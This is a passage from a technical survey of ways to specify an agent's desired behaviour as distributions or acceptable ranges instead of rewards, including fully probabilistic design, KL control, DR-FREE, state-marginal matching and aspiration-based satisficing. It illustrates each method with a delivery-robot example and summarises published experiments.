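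The same ideal also applies to the dry floor, where fast and slow runs both slip 5% of the time. Both penalties are therefore zero, and the robot drives fast half the time, as the designer wanted. One description of good runs gives a policy for each of the two environments, and an adaptive agent can use these policies as its operating modes. This leaves the designer less work than Ortega and Braun's framework does, but someone still has to run the recursion for every environment on the list.

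Kárný and Guy's solution also covers states that the agent can't observe, such as the condition of the floor. The agent then averages each penalty over its current belief. With equal belief in both floors, the penalty for driving fast is 0.278, and the robot drives fast with probability 0.431. Drawing one of the two modes at random gives almost the same probability, 0.432. Over many runs the two methods differ, because the recursion also accounts for what the robot will learn from each action. Solving it is therefore the full planning problem with divergence in place of reward, and Kárný and Guy name the amount of computation this takes as the main obstacle.

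If $P^I$ gives an action probability zero, the multiplication keeps it at zero, so the designer can forbid an action outright. However, the designer may be unable to forbid an outcome. The robot sometimes slips at either speed, so if the ideal gave slipping probability zero, both speeds would have infinite penalties and every policy would be infinitely far from the ideal.

The choice of the KL divergence follows from a set of axioms for the method. Kárný and Kroupa (2012) proposed them in *Axiomatisation of fully probabilistic design*, and Kárný (2020) refined them in *Axiomatisation of Fully Probabilistic Design Revisited*. Kárný and Molnárová explain that the axioms single out this divergence because it keeps unrelated tasks separate. If one computation designs policies for both the delivery robot and a lift in another building, the joint divergence is the sum of the two individual ones,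 and neither policy affects the other. With other measures, a change to the lift can alter how often the robot drives fast. Kárný and Molnárová accept that a designer who never combines unrelated tasks could use another divergence.

### KL control

In a related method, KL control, the designer sets a cost for undesirable states, and the controller balances this cost against divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. Garrabé and Russo distinguish the two methods by what the agent chooses. In fully probabilistic design, it chooses a policy, and the environment then responds to its actions. In KL control, it chooses the probabilities of the next states directly.

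Suppose the robot slips on 40% of its runs when nobody controls it, and the designer assigns a cost of 4 to a slip. For a single step, KL control multiplies the uncontrolled probability of each outcome by $e$ to the minus cost and normalises:

$$\frac{0.4\,e^{-4}}{0.4\,e^{-4}+0.6}\approx 0.012$$

KL control gives a slip rate of 1.2%, which is impossible here because the robot slips on at least 5% of runs at any speed. The method suits systems whose controller can shape the next state almost freely.

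In his 2020 paper, Kárný describes KL control as an independently proposed special case of his own method. Without a cost, KL control does not change the system's uncontrolled behaviour, so the designer needs something like a reward to specify the desired behaviour. In Kárný's method, the designer can specify it with the ideal distribution alone.

### Is the ideal a reward in disguise?

The ideal gives every trajectory a probability, and the logarithm of that probability is a numerical score, so to some extent the designer has still written a reward. As with a single choice of speed, minimising the divergence means maximising the expected score plus an entropy, here that of the agent's whole trajectories. This entropy comes from variation in both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Adding these two contributions to the score one at a time changes what the robot does on the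 wet floor.

| What the robot maximises | Probability of driving fast |
|---|---|
| Expected logarithm of the ideal | 0 |
| The same, plus the entropy of its actions | 0.263 |
| The same, plus the entropy of actions and outcomes | 0.364 |

The second row shows the result of using the logarithm of the ideal as the reward in a standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds a bonus for varied actions but not for varied outcomes. The divergence includes a bonus for varied outcomes, which is larger for a fast run on the wet floor because its outcome is far less predictable than a slow run's. Without this bonus, the robot is more cautious than the method intends.

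The designer can repair the conversion, because the entropy of the outcomes depends only on the state and the action. A reward equal to the expected value of $\ln(Q^I/Q)$, plus $\ln P^I$ for the action, reproduces the policy exactly if the algorithm also adds the entropy of the actions. The conversion also works in the other direction, since a utility and a reference distribution together define an ideal. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* considers an agent that maximises expected utility $U$ minus $1/\beta$ times its divergence from a reference distribution $q$. The agent's best behaviour is proportional to $q\,e^{\beta U}$.

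Two differences from an ordinary reward remain. First, the entropy of the actions can't be part of a reward for states and actions, because an action's contribution to the entropy depends on how often the policy chooses it. Second, the repaired reward contains $Q$, so it changes with the environment. Driving fast scores 0.556 less than driving slowly on the wet floor, but exactly the same on the dry one. The single ideal therefore corresponds to a different reward in each operating mode. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) likewise distinguishes methods that trade utility against uncertainty from methods that minimise deviation from a reference model, even though both lead to similar formulas.

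Kárný replies that fully probabilistic design is strictly more general than the Markov decision process. If the designer specifies no ideal policy and accepts whatever policy results, the two policies cancel in the divergence, leaving an ordinary decision process with the loss $\ln(Q/Q^I)$. The best policy for that process needs no randomness, and on the wet floor it is to drive slowly every time.

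Converting a loss into an ideal distribution takes more care than the reverse. A designer might try to encode a loss $L$ by making the ideal response proportional to $Q\,e^{-L}$, again leaving the policy open. Kárný and Molnárová warn that this fails because the factor that normalises the ideal depends on the action. If the robot had a third speed at which it always slipped, the normalised ideal would also give a slip probability 1 at that speed, so the worst action would incur no penalty.

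The working construction applies the loss to whole trajectories and makes the ideal distribution proportional to $\tilde G\,e^{-L/\lambda}$, where $\tilde G$ is a reference distribution that gives every trajectory some probability and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The resulting policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\lambda$ times the divergence of the loss-minimising behaviour from $\tilde G$. If that divergence is finite, the bound goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. If each slip on the wet floor adds 1 to the loss and the reference policy drives fast half the time, the bound is $0.69\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the robot drives fast on 2.9% of runs and slips on about 6% of them, one percentage point above the minimum.

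So a design can approximate any Markov decision task with a finite achievable loss arbitrarily well, but many designs have no Markov decision equivalent, because a design's best policy is generally random and an ordinary reward can't single out a random policy, as the 80% mixture showed. Kárný's argument therefore refutes the claim that an ideal is an ordinary reward, but not the weaker claim that an ideal amounts to a reward plus an entropy bonus, which the calculation above supports.

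That bonus may be useful to an agent that is still learning, because random actions reveal things about the environment. Kárný and Hůla (2018), in *Balancing Exploitation and Exploration via Fully Probabilistic Design of Decision Policies*, tested this in simulated environments with 10 states, 5 actions and only 10 steps to learn. They ran each policy 100,000 times and compared fully probabilistic design with several standard ways of adding random exploration. In the first environment, the best performer was an agent that planned with its current best estimates and never deliberately explored. In the second, a version of the design that tuned $\lambda$ as it learned gained the most, about 2%. They measured success by reward, so the experiment shows a small, occasional benefit from randomness but doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour matched a desired distribution.

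*Fully probabilistic design of strategies with estimator* (Kárný, 2022) addresses how to choose an ideal for an agent that estimates its environment while acting. The resulting policy explores less as the agent learns.

### When the environment model is wrong

The penalties depend on $Q$, which in practice is a model. Suppose the robot uses the dry-floor model on the wet floor. Both penalties are then zero, so it drives fast half the time and slips on 22.5% of its runs, even though it calculates its distance from the ideal as zero. In larger problems, the minimisation makes this worse because it favours actions whose predicted consequences are close to the ideal, including those for which the prediction is wrong.

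Kárný and Molnárová note that optimising over a long future can amplify such errors until the system becomes unstable. They therefore discount later steps, which reduces the influence of distant, unreliable predictions. They warn that discounting too heavily shortens the agent's effective horizon and can also destabilise the system.

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, prepare for the worst instead. Their method, DR-FREE, considers every environment whose KL divergence from the trained model $\bar Q$ is at most a radius $\eta$, which can differ between states and actions. It then looks for the policy that does best in the least favourable of these environments:

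$$\min_{P}\;\max_{Q:\;D(Q\|\bar Q)\le\eta}\;\Big\{D(G\,\|\,G^I)+\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\Big\}$$

The quantity in braces is the free energy, a term also used in active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. The designer can multiply the ideal by $e^{-\text{cost}}$ and normalise, which absorbs the cost into the ideal, so the problem is still to match a distribution. The maximisation ranges over infinitely many environments, but Shafiei and colleagues reduce it to a convex problem in one scalar variable for each state and action. The policy keeps its earlier form, with a worst-case penalty in the exponent.

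Suppose the delivery robot's trained model predicts a 5% slip rate at both speeds. This matches the ideal, so the worst-case penalty for each speed equals its radius. A radius of 0.556 for fast runs is just large enough to include the wet floor's 40% slip rate. If the radius for slow runs is zero, the robot drives fast with probability 0.364, the same as if its model had predicted the wet floor's slip rate. It is equally cautious on a dry floor, where the protection isn't needed. If the designer gives slow runs the same radius, both penalties are 0.556, normalisation cancels them, and the robot drives fast half the time again. The method protects the robot only if the radius is larger for the actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

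### Experiments with robust policies

Shafiei and colleagues tasked small wheeled robots with reaching a goal in a 3-by-2-metre arena without hitting obstacles. They trained the model on data with deliberately shifted position recordings. The ideal distribution encoded the goal, and a separate cost encoded the obstacles. With DR-FREE, the robot reached the goal in every experiment. With the radius set to zero, it crashed unless the shortest path was clear, and planning further ahead did not help. A radius of zero was enough when the model matched the environment exactly, so the model error probably caused the crashes.

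A larger radius can be less safe. When Shafiei and colleagues increased it by 50%, the robot drove straight towards the goal and into an obstacle. The radius was smallest near the goal, and once the differences in radius outweighed the obstacle cost, the policy steered the robot towards well-understood places even when they were unsafe.

They also compared DR-FREE with maximum diffusion reinforcement learning (MaxDiff), which favours paths that spread widely over the possible states. They ran MaxDiff 12 times at each of many settings. It always reached the goal at its best settings, but did so in only 25% to 40% of runs at the shortest planning horizons. The direct comparison used a horizon of 2, where MaxDiff did worst, and DR-FREE succeeded consistently with the same reference distribution. A designer who has time to tune MaxDiff might therefore see no difference between the two methods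 on this task.

In a harder simulation, a four-legged robot with 29 state variables had to move forward for 1,000 steps without entering a state that ends the episode. In 30 experiments, the DR-FREE robot never failed. The version with zero radius failed in 6% of episodes, MaxDiff in 20%, and a standard path-planning controller in 23%. DR-FREE also had the highest average reward. The gap between 0% and 6% is only about two runs in 30, so the average reward is better evidence that the radius helped.

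DR-FREE needs a trained model and a known cost before it starts. In *Learning-Based Robust Control*, Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) have the agent learn both during the task, and use MaxDiff's spreading behaviour as the ideal response of the environment. They also guard against errors in the cost by treating its running total as one more state variable, so that an error in the cost is treated as a prediction error. If the cost may be off by $\Delta$ and its noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the designer adds $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the radius.

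On a simulated running robot, Jesawada and colleagues' method reached the goal in 18 of 20 trials after training, while MaxDiff reached it in 6. Both controllers planned only one step ahead. This isolates the effect of the radius but may have put MaxDiff at a disadvantage, since it performed poorly at short horizons in the arena. Jesawada and colleagues then transferred a model trained in simulation to a real robot arm without further tuning. They show the arm moving a cube directly across a table, and lifting it when an obstacle was in the way. They don't report a success rate for the real arm or compare their method with another on it.

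For a pick-and-place task with obstacles, they also multiplied the radius by a range of factors and ran five trials with each.

| Factor on the radius | Average cost (best = 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MaxDiff) | 1.87 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 80% |
| 100 | 9.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 56.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0% |

A moderate radius almost halved the cost, but MaxDiff completed this task every time too. The failures at the bottom of the table have the same cause as the crash in the arena. Jesawada and colleagues set the radius to the divergence between a distribution centred on the goal and the model's prediction of the next state. The radius therefore grows with the predicted distance from the goal, whether or not the model is accurate there. Scaling it up makes the arm move faster towards the goal and respond less to obstacles.

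A designer may also be unsure of the ideal itself. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, let the ideal response vary within a radius and prepare for the least favourable version. This problem is harder because the inner search is no longer convex and the designer can no longer absorb a cost into the ideal. They propose an iterative algorithm and test it by balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The pendulum settled at the target over 100 simulations, but they didn't compare the algorithm with any other method. Their cost function already penalised any departure from upright, so a controller that ignored the ideal would have had the same target.

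## Desired behaviour as a long-run distribution over states

In fully probabilistic design, the designer gives a probability for every step of a run, but often the designer's requirement is coarser. A building manager may want a cleaning robot to work 70% of the time and sit in its charging dock for the other 30%, without caring when it does each. This requirement is a distribution over states instead of trajectories. It gives the share of time the agent should spend in each state once its behaviour has settled.

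### When shares of time settle

With a fixed policy and environment, the robot's state forms a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities of its next state depend only on its current one. Let $M(s'\mid s)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step. A distribution $d$ over the states is stationary if one more step leaves it unchanged:

$$d(s')=\sum_s d(s)\,M(s'\mid s)$$

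Suppose the cleaning robot returns to its dock with probability 0.3 on each working step and leaves with probability 0.7 on each docked step. If it works 70% of the time, it enters the dock on $0.7\times0.3=21\%$ of all steps and leaves it on $0.3\times0.7=21\%$. These rates are equal, so the distribution of 70% working and 30% docked is stationary.

A chain is ergodic if the shares of time that a single long run spends in each state approach the stationary distribution wherever the run starts. *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) cites the theorem that this convergence happens with probability 1 in any finite set of states that the agent never leaves and in which it can get from every state to every other.

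The cleaning robot would break this condition if it started by entering one of two rooms whose doors lock behind it. Suppose it is equally likely to enter either room, and works 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The average over many runs is 70%, but the robot doesn't work 70% of the time in any single run. A designer who specifies a long-run distribution therefore has to say whether it applies to each run or to the average over runs.

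### What the shares leave open

Dividing both switching probabilities by ten, to 0.03 and 0.07, still gives 70% working and 30% docked, because the flows in both directions shrink by the same factor. The robot then switches a tenth as often. A timetable of seven working steps followed by three docked ones gives the same shares without randomness.

| | Switches with 0.3 and 0.7 | Switches with 0.03 and 0.07 | Timetable |
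|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time working | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Switches per 1,000 steps | 420 | 42 | 200 |
| Average working spell, in steps | 3.3 | 33 | 7 |
| Ten-step periods with exactly seven working steps | 27% | 4% | 100% |
| Ten-step periods without a switch | 3% | 69% | 0% |

If the battery lasts 20 steps, the slow switcher runs out of power during more than half of its working spells, while the fast one almost never does. The specification treats them as equally good.

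Klaška and colleagues study this problem with a machine that should run 90% of the time and undergo maintenance for the other 10%. Ideally, every ten steps would include exactly one maintenance step. The best policy that looks only at the current state achieves this in 43% of ten-step periods. A randomised policy with a little memory reaches 74%, and one that counts nine running steps before each maintenance step reaches 100%. Earlier work found efficient algorithms for achieving a given long-run distribution. Klaška and colleagues prove that achieving it exactly within a limited number of steps is NP-hard, even in an environment without randomness, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. They propose an approximate method that rewards a policy for matching the long-run shares, returning to states at regular intervals and choosing less randomly.

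A designer who cares how often the agent switches can specify shares for pairs of states and actions. These shares distinguish the fast switcher, which goes to its dock on 21% of steps, from the slow one, which does so on 2.1%. *SR-Reward* (2025), a paper on learning from demonstrations, notes that such a distribution corresponds to exactly one policy. Specifying it therefore means specifying a complete policy, which removes the freedom that shares of states alone leave to the agent.

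An adaptive agent can use that freedom. In a cluttered building, half of the robot's attempts to dock might fail. If it still tries to dock with probability 0.3 when working, it succeeds with probability 0.15 and spends 82% of its time working. To return to working 70% of the time, it can try to dock with probability 0.6 or halve its probability of leaving the dock. A single long-run distribution thus supplies the policies for several operating modes, as an ideal distribution over trajectories does.

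Discounting changes the specification. *SEMDICE* (2025), which concerns agents that visit states as evenly as possible, defines a discounted version of the distribution in which the state at time $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a start in the dock, working receives 69% of the weight for the fast switcher but only 64% for the slow one, because the slow one takes longer to settle.

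### The mountain car

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, used a long-run distribution to specify a task that researchers usually define with a reward. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it first has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues described the desired result as a bell-shaped distribution over position and velocity, centred on the parking place.

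They first changed the environment by adding artificial forces that depended on the car's position and velocity. They adjusted these forces until the car's long-run distribution was as close as possible to the desired one in KL divergence. With these forces, the car rolled backwards, gathered speed and came to rest at the parking place with its engine off.

The agent then spent 16 trials in this landscape, unable to act. Random pushes moved the car around, and the agent learned to predict its motion. Afterwards, Friston and colleagues removed the artificial forces, stopped the learning and let the agent use the engine.

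The agent chose its actions by active inference, which reduces free energy by revising the agent's predictions (perception) or by making its sensations match them (action). Free energy here is an upper bound on surprise, a measure of how improbable the agent's sensations are under its model. The agent confidently predicted that the car would roll back and then climb, so it used the engine to replace the missing forces. The car reversed, climbed the hill and stayed there with the help of a small steady force. A simulated gust of wind hardly disturbed it, because the agent counteracted motion it had not predicted.

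The agent's behaviour depended on how much weight it gave its expectations relative to its senses. As Friston and colleagues reduced this weight, the car first rocked back and forth for longer than necessary, then kept oscillating at the bottom, and finally stopped counteracting gravity.

The experiment shows that an agent can carry out a task that requires moving away from the goal without receiving a reward or computing the value of any state. The demonstration was small, with two state variables and little noise. The agent started with the correct form of the equations and only had to learn their parameters. Friston and colleagues show example runs but don't report a success rate or compare the agent with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

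Friston and colleagues raise the obvious criticism that the designers did all the hard work. To build the training landscape, the designers had to find forces that bring the car to its goal, and the agent only learned the result as a prior expectation. Friston and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that the agent itself never has to optimise a policy, since "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They add that nobody supplies a desired distribution in nature, where an animal's desirable states are simply those it can keep returning to.

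The reply fairly describes the agent's computation, but it doesn't help a designer who lacks a model of the environment. Friston and colleagues needed the full equations of the landscape to compute its long-run distribution. Their agent also stores its goal and its knowledge of the environment in the same parameters. If it had kept learning on the real hill, it would probably have discovered that nothing pulls the car to the top, and unlearned its goal. An operating mode avoids this by keeping the hypothesis about the environment separate from the policy.

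Later versions of active inference state the goal more directly, as a preferred distribution over outcomes. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) accept that a reward can be read as the logarithm of such a preference. But they note that maximising this reward is not the same as matching the preference, as with the ideal distribution over trajectories.

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from the outcomes they encounter. They acknowledge that such an agent may settle into a niche that minimises reward. Learned preferences may suit a model of an animal, but a designer who wants a particular distribution has to keep the preferences fixed.

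Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) judge in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference has not yet delivered major practical gains over the best reinforcement learning methods. Their algorithm substantially improves performance on a range of control tasks. It uses the theory's account of how to organise perception, but it specifies desired behaviour with an ordinary reward function instead of a desired distribution.

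### Matching states instead of actions

State-marginal matching trains an agent directly towards a distribution over states, without a specially built training landscape. The state marginal is the share of steps that an agent spends in each state, usually over episodes of fixed length. Much of the interest in the method comes from imitation learning, where an agent that copies a demonstrator's actions can still spend the wrong share of its time in each state.

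Suppose a demonstrator operates the cleaning robot with switching probabilities of 0.03 and 0.07, and behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions, estimates them as 0.02 and 0.08. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but the copy works 80% of the time instead of 70%. A method that compares shares of time would detect and correct this error.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, asked why inverse reinforcement learning needs far fewer recordings than behaviour cloning. They identified two differences. First, behaviour cloning compares only the actions in the states the demonstrator visited, while the successful inverse methods also compare how often the agent visits each state. Second, behaviour cloning minimises a KL divergence whose first argument is the demonstrator's distribution, while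 AIRL, one of the inverse methods, minimises one whose first argument is the agent's.

To separate the two, they built FAIRL, which compares states and actions as AIRL does but puts the demonstrator first. They trained all three methods on simulated walking and running bodies, with these average returns after four recordings:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
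| Behaviour cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, so the order of the divergence can't explain the gap. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mainly from matching the demonstrator's states. Some of the gap may also come from practice, because AIRL and FAIRL both practise in the simulator, while behaviour cloning learns only from the recordings. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept every twentieth step of those recordings. But an agent can't match its states to the demonstrator's without observing its own, so the effects of practice and matching are hard to separate.

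### Targets drawn by hand

Ghasemipour and colleagues then replaced the demonstrator with distributions they wrote themselves. Their general method, f-MAX, needs only samples from the target distribution. A neural network learns to distinguish these samples from the states the agent visits. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the network's output as a temporary reward, as in each round of Zahavy and colleagues' game.

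In the pushing task, a simulated arm with seven joints has to push a cylinder to a goal. A short program generated the target distribution over the positions of the arm's tip and the cylinder. In half of the samples, the tip is on a straight line towards the cylinder, which stays at its starting position. In the other half, both are at the goal, with a small random spread. No sample has the cylinder between its starting position and the goal, so no arm could match the target exactly, and the agent had to work out how to push the cylinder by itself.

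The agent learned to push the cylinder towards the goal, although Ghasemipour and colleagues say this is far from what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's usual reward. In a second task, a robot gripper had to spread a block's positions evenly over part of a table. The trained policies moved the block around this region and kept it inside. The paper reports both results only in pictures and videos, without scores, so they show that hand-drawn targets can guide an agent but not how reliably.

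Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that an agent may never discover parts of a target that lie far apart. They also note that the method needs a lot of fresh experience, because each policy change alters which states the agent visits.

### Turning a state distribution into a reward

The temporary reward in f-MAX is of no use once training ends. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, instead look for a fixed reward $r(s)$ that would lead a newly trained agent to the wanted distribution. Their agent maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied actions with weight $\alpha$. After each round of training, they estimate the agent's state distribution $\rho$, compare it with the target $\rho^*$, and adjust the reward along the gradient

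$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}h\!\left(\frac{\rho^*(s_t)}{\rho(s_t)}\right),\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla r(s_t)\right)$$

The covariance is over trajectories of $T$ steps. For the KL divergence with the agent's distribution as the first argument, $h(u)=1-\ln u$. The update raises the reward on trajectories through states that the agent visits too rarely.

If the cleaning robot can choose its next state freely and starts with no reward, it works half the time. With $\alpha=1$, the gradient for the score of a working step is then −0.21, so the score rises until it reaches about 0.85, where the robot works 70% of the time. At this score, a working robot stops with probability 0.3 at each step and an idle one resumes with probability 0.7, because the bonus for varied actions favours frequent switching. The bonus therefore determines how long spells last, which the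 designer left open, and a designer who wanted long spells would get the wrong robot.

Ni and colleagues tested two hand-written target distributions on a simulated arm with two joints. One concentrated the fingertip's position around a single point, and the other divided it equally between two points. Versions of f-IRL came closest to the targets, while the competing methods converged unstably, but the paper only plots the divergences during training and doesn't give final values. The two-point target is ambiguous in the same way as the locked rooms, because an arm can match it either by visiting both points in every 30-step episode or by picking one point at random each episode.

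Ni and colleagues tested imitation from a single recording on four simulated bodies. With the demonstrator first, f-IRL reached between 82% and 94% of the demonstrator's return. Maximum entropy IRL, an older inverse method, did about as well on three of the bodies but reached only 54% on the four-legged ant. The agent-first version of f-MAX reached between 49% and 94%, and they found it extremely sensitive to its settings. Behaviour cloning reached 0% on all four bodies.

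Because the reward is fixed, it can also train an agent in a changed environment. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy ant and used it to train one with two disabled legs. The disabled ant scored 141, compared with 146 for maximum entropy IRL and 316 for an ant trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −30.

Using the same reward in a new environment does not preserve the specified distribution, though. If the cleaning robot keeps its score of 0.85 in the cluttered building, where half of its docking attempts fail, it works about 80% of the time instead of 70%. If the designer requires 70%, the robot has to match the distribution again in each environment.

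### Holding a distribution steady

All these methods compare an average over steps with the target. This average can match the target even while the behaviour keeps oscillating. If every robot in a fleet starts the same timetable at the same time and works for 70% of it, the fleet's average is 70%, but at any moment either all or none of the robots are working.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, therefore require the state distribution to converge to the target, and to stay near it if it starts nearby. Their agent chooses actions based on the current distribution and receives a penalty at each step for its distance from the target. They prove that the policy with the lowest total penalty meets both requirements under certain conditions, including that the agent doesn't discount later penalties and that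 some policy can hold the distribution at the target once it is reached. Without discounting, the total penalty is finite only if the distances shrink towards zero.

Shen and colleagues tested a practical version of this approach on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The target was a band of speeds just below a limit, with the body held level. The policy received the mean and spread of recent speed and pitch readings. They compared several agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents also had a constraint on how often they could exceed the speed limit.

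| Agent | Distance from target speeds | Steps over the limit per episode | Steps near the full target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.98 | 219 | 1% |
| SAC with speed constraint | 0.73 | 7 | 23% |
| Target in the reward, no constraint | 0.81 | 406 | 40% |
| Target in the reward, with constraint | 0.13 | 1 | 99% |

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in speed that turns one distribution into the other. The target worked well only with the constraint. Without the constraint, only two of five training runs stayed within the band. All the agents also received the benchmark's usual reward for running fast, which conflicts with a speed limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence for adding a target distribution to a reward than for replacing the reward. Shen and colleagues did not check whether the trained runners met their stability conditions.

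A distribution can also describe a population at one moment. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a large population of identical agents to reach a target distribution at a final time. This generally works only if individual agents randomise. If a fleet of cleaning robots starts in the dock and follows one deterministic rule, either all of them leave or none do. In the simulations, the final distribution came very close to the target, and slightly less close when random disturbances affected the whole population at once.

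*Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (2025) sets lower and upper bounds on how often agents visit each state, instead of requiring exact frequencies. For example, several technicians working independently may together have to inspect each site often enough. Finding suitable schedules is harder for several technicians than for one, partly because their schedules may repeat with different periods.

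## Acceptable ranges instead of a best outcome

Upper and lower bounds on how often technicians visit a site allow many schedules without ranking them. Herbert Simon's satisficing treats outcomes the same way. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets it. In Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a person selling a house treats any offer of $15,000 or more as good enough. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. If someone has several criteria with no common unit, such as a job's salary and climate, each can have its own threshold. Simon wanted to explain how people decide without the information and computing power needed to find the best option.

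### Passing a range from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) uses ranges for a different reason: maximising a slightly wrong score can lead to extreme actions. The designer chooses one or more evaluation metrics, such as parcels delivered and battery charge used. Each step adds something to each metric, as a reward would, but a higher total isn't necessarily better. The designer then specifies an aspiration set of acceptable expected totals. For a shopping agent, it could contain every combination of ten apples and oranges that costs at most one euro per item. The set has to be convex, so any mixture of two acceptable points is also acceptable.

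The agent first checks whether it can reach the set. Dima and colleagues assume a known Markov decision process that never returns to an earlier state, so the agent can work backwards from the end. Let $f(s,a,s')$ be what a step adds to the metrics, and $\mathcal F(s)$ the set of expected totals that some policy can still achieve from state $s$. For each action,

$$\mathcal F(s,a)=\sum_{s'}Q(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal F(s')\big)$$

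where a sum of sets contains every sum that takes one point from each. $\mathcal F(s)$ consists of all mixtures of these sets over the available actions. If the aspiration set doesn't overlap $\mathcal F$ at the start, no policy can satisfy it, and the designer has to ask for something else.

These sets can have very many corners, so the agent approximates them with a simpler shape spanned by one more reference policy than there are metrics. With a single metric, the shape is an interval, and the two policies minimise and maximise the total. The agent therefore still solves the maximisation problem, although only to find the limits, so it loses Simon's saving in computation.

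Suppose the delivery robot makes one round in the morning and one in the afternoon, and delivers 5 parcels on a short round and 15 on a long one. Its expected total can be anything from 10 to 30, so it can satisfy a request for 18 to 22 parcels. After a short morning round, the expected total can still be anything from 10 to 20, and after a long one, anything from 20 to 30. The robot shifts the requested range just far enough to fit into each of these, which gives 16 to 20 and 20 to 24. Mixing the two shifted ranges equally gives 18 to 22 again, so the robot chooses its morning round by tossing a fair coin.

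If the coin selects the short round, the robot subtracts the 5 parcels it has delivered, which leaves a range of 11 to 15 for the afternoon. It must then choose the long round with a probability of at least 0.6. After a long morning round, the remaining range is 5 to 9, so the robot can choose another long round with a probability of at most 0.4. When the next state depends on chance, the agent gives each possible state its own range, and the average of these ranges must stay within the range for the action. The agent shrinks any range that would otherwise not fit.

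Because every step keeps the remaining range reachable, the expected total is certain to fall in the aspiration set if the model of the environment is correct. Like an ideal distribution, one aspiration set can be used for several operating modes. But an adaptive agent needs a separate check that the set is reachable in each environment, since 18 parcels may be possible on a dry floor but not on a wet one.

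The method needs little computation for a guarantee of this kind. Preparing an episode takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Simulations in random environments suggest that this time is also proportional to the number of metrics, but Dima and colleagues couldn't prove this. Choosing an action then takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. In the worst case, this time grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics, so doubling the number of metrics could make each choice take 16 times as long.

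### Spending the remaining freedom on safety

Many policies usually satisfy the same aspiration set, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. At each step, it picks one candidate action freely, by any criterion the designer likes, and several others that could correct the expected total in different directions. It then makes the free candidate as probable as the range allows. After a short morning round, the robot may pick another short round as its free candidate, but it can then make that round with a probability of at most 0.4. If it picks the free candidate by coin toss every afternoon, it delivers 20 parcels on 80% of days, 10 on 10% and 30 on 10%. If it always picks the round it did not make in the morning, it delivers 20 every day.

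Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for safety. One is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people. Another, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or malfunctioned. In an environment without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent, so a low value means little can go wrong later. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. Instead, the agent combines them into a score and makes low-scoring actions more probable. They do not test whether these criteria make an agent safer.

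### Twenty parcels on average

The guarantee covers only the expected total. Suppose the robot has just two plans, one delivering 10 parcels a day and the other 30. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected total of 20, the middle of the requested range, but the robot misses the range by 8 parcels every day. This may be fine for a warehouse where surpluses and shortages cancel out over a month, but it is no use to a hospital ward that needs 20 meals a day.

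A preference for low variance helps only if a steadier plan exists. Changing the metric is a better remedy. Dima and colleagues show that a metric can record whether an event happened, in which case its expected value is the event's probability. The designer can define a metric that is 1 if the day's total is between 18 and 22 and 0 otherwise, and ask for an expected value of at least 0.95. With only the two bad plans available, this request fails the initial check, so the designer learns of the problem before the robot delivers anything. With a morning and an afternoon round, the robot can satisfy the request with one short round and one long one.

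Simon's own rule is stricter. It accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, so it excludes the coin toss between 10 and 30. But in an environment where any option can go wrong with a small probability, it may exclude all of them.

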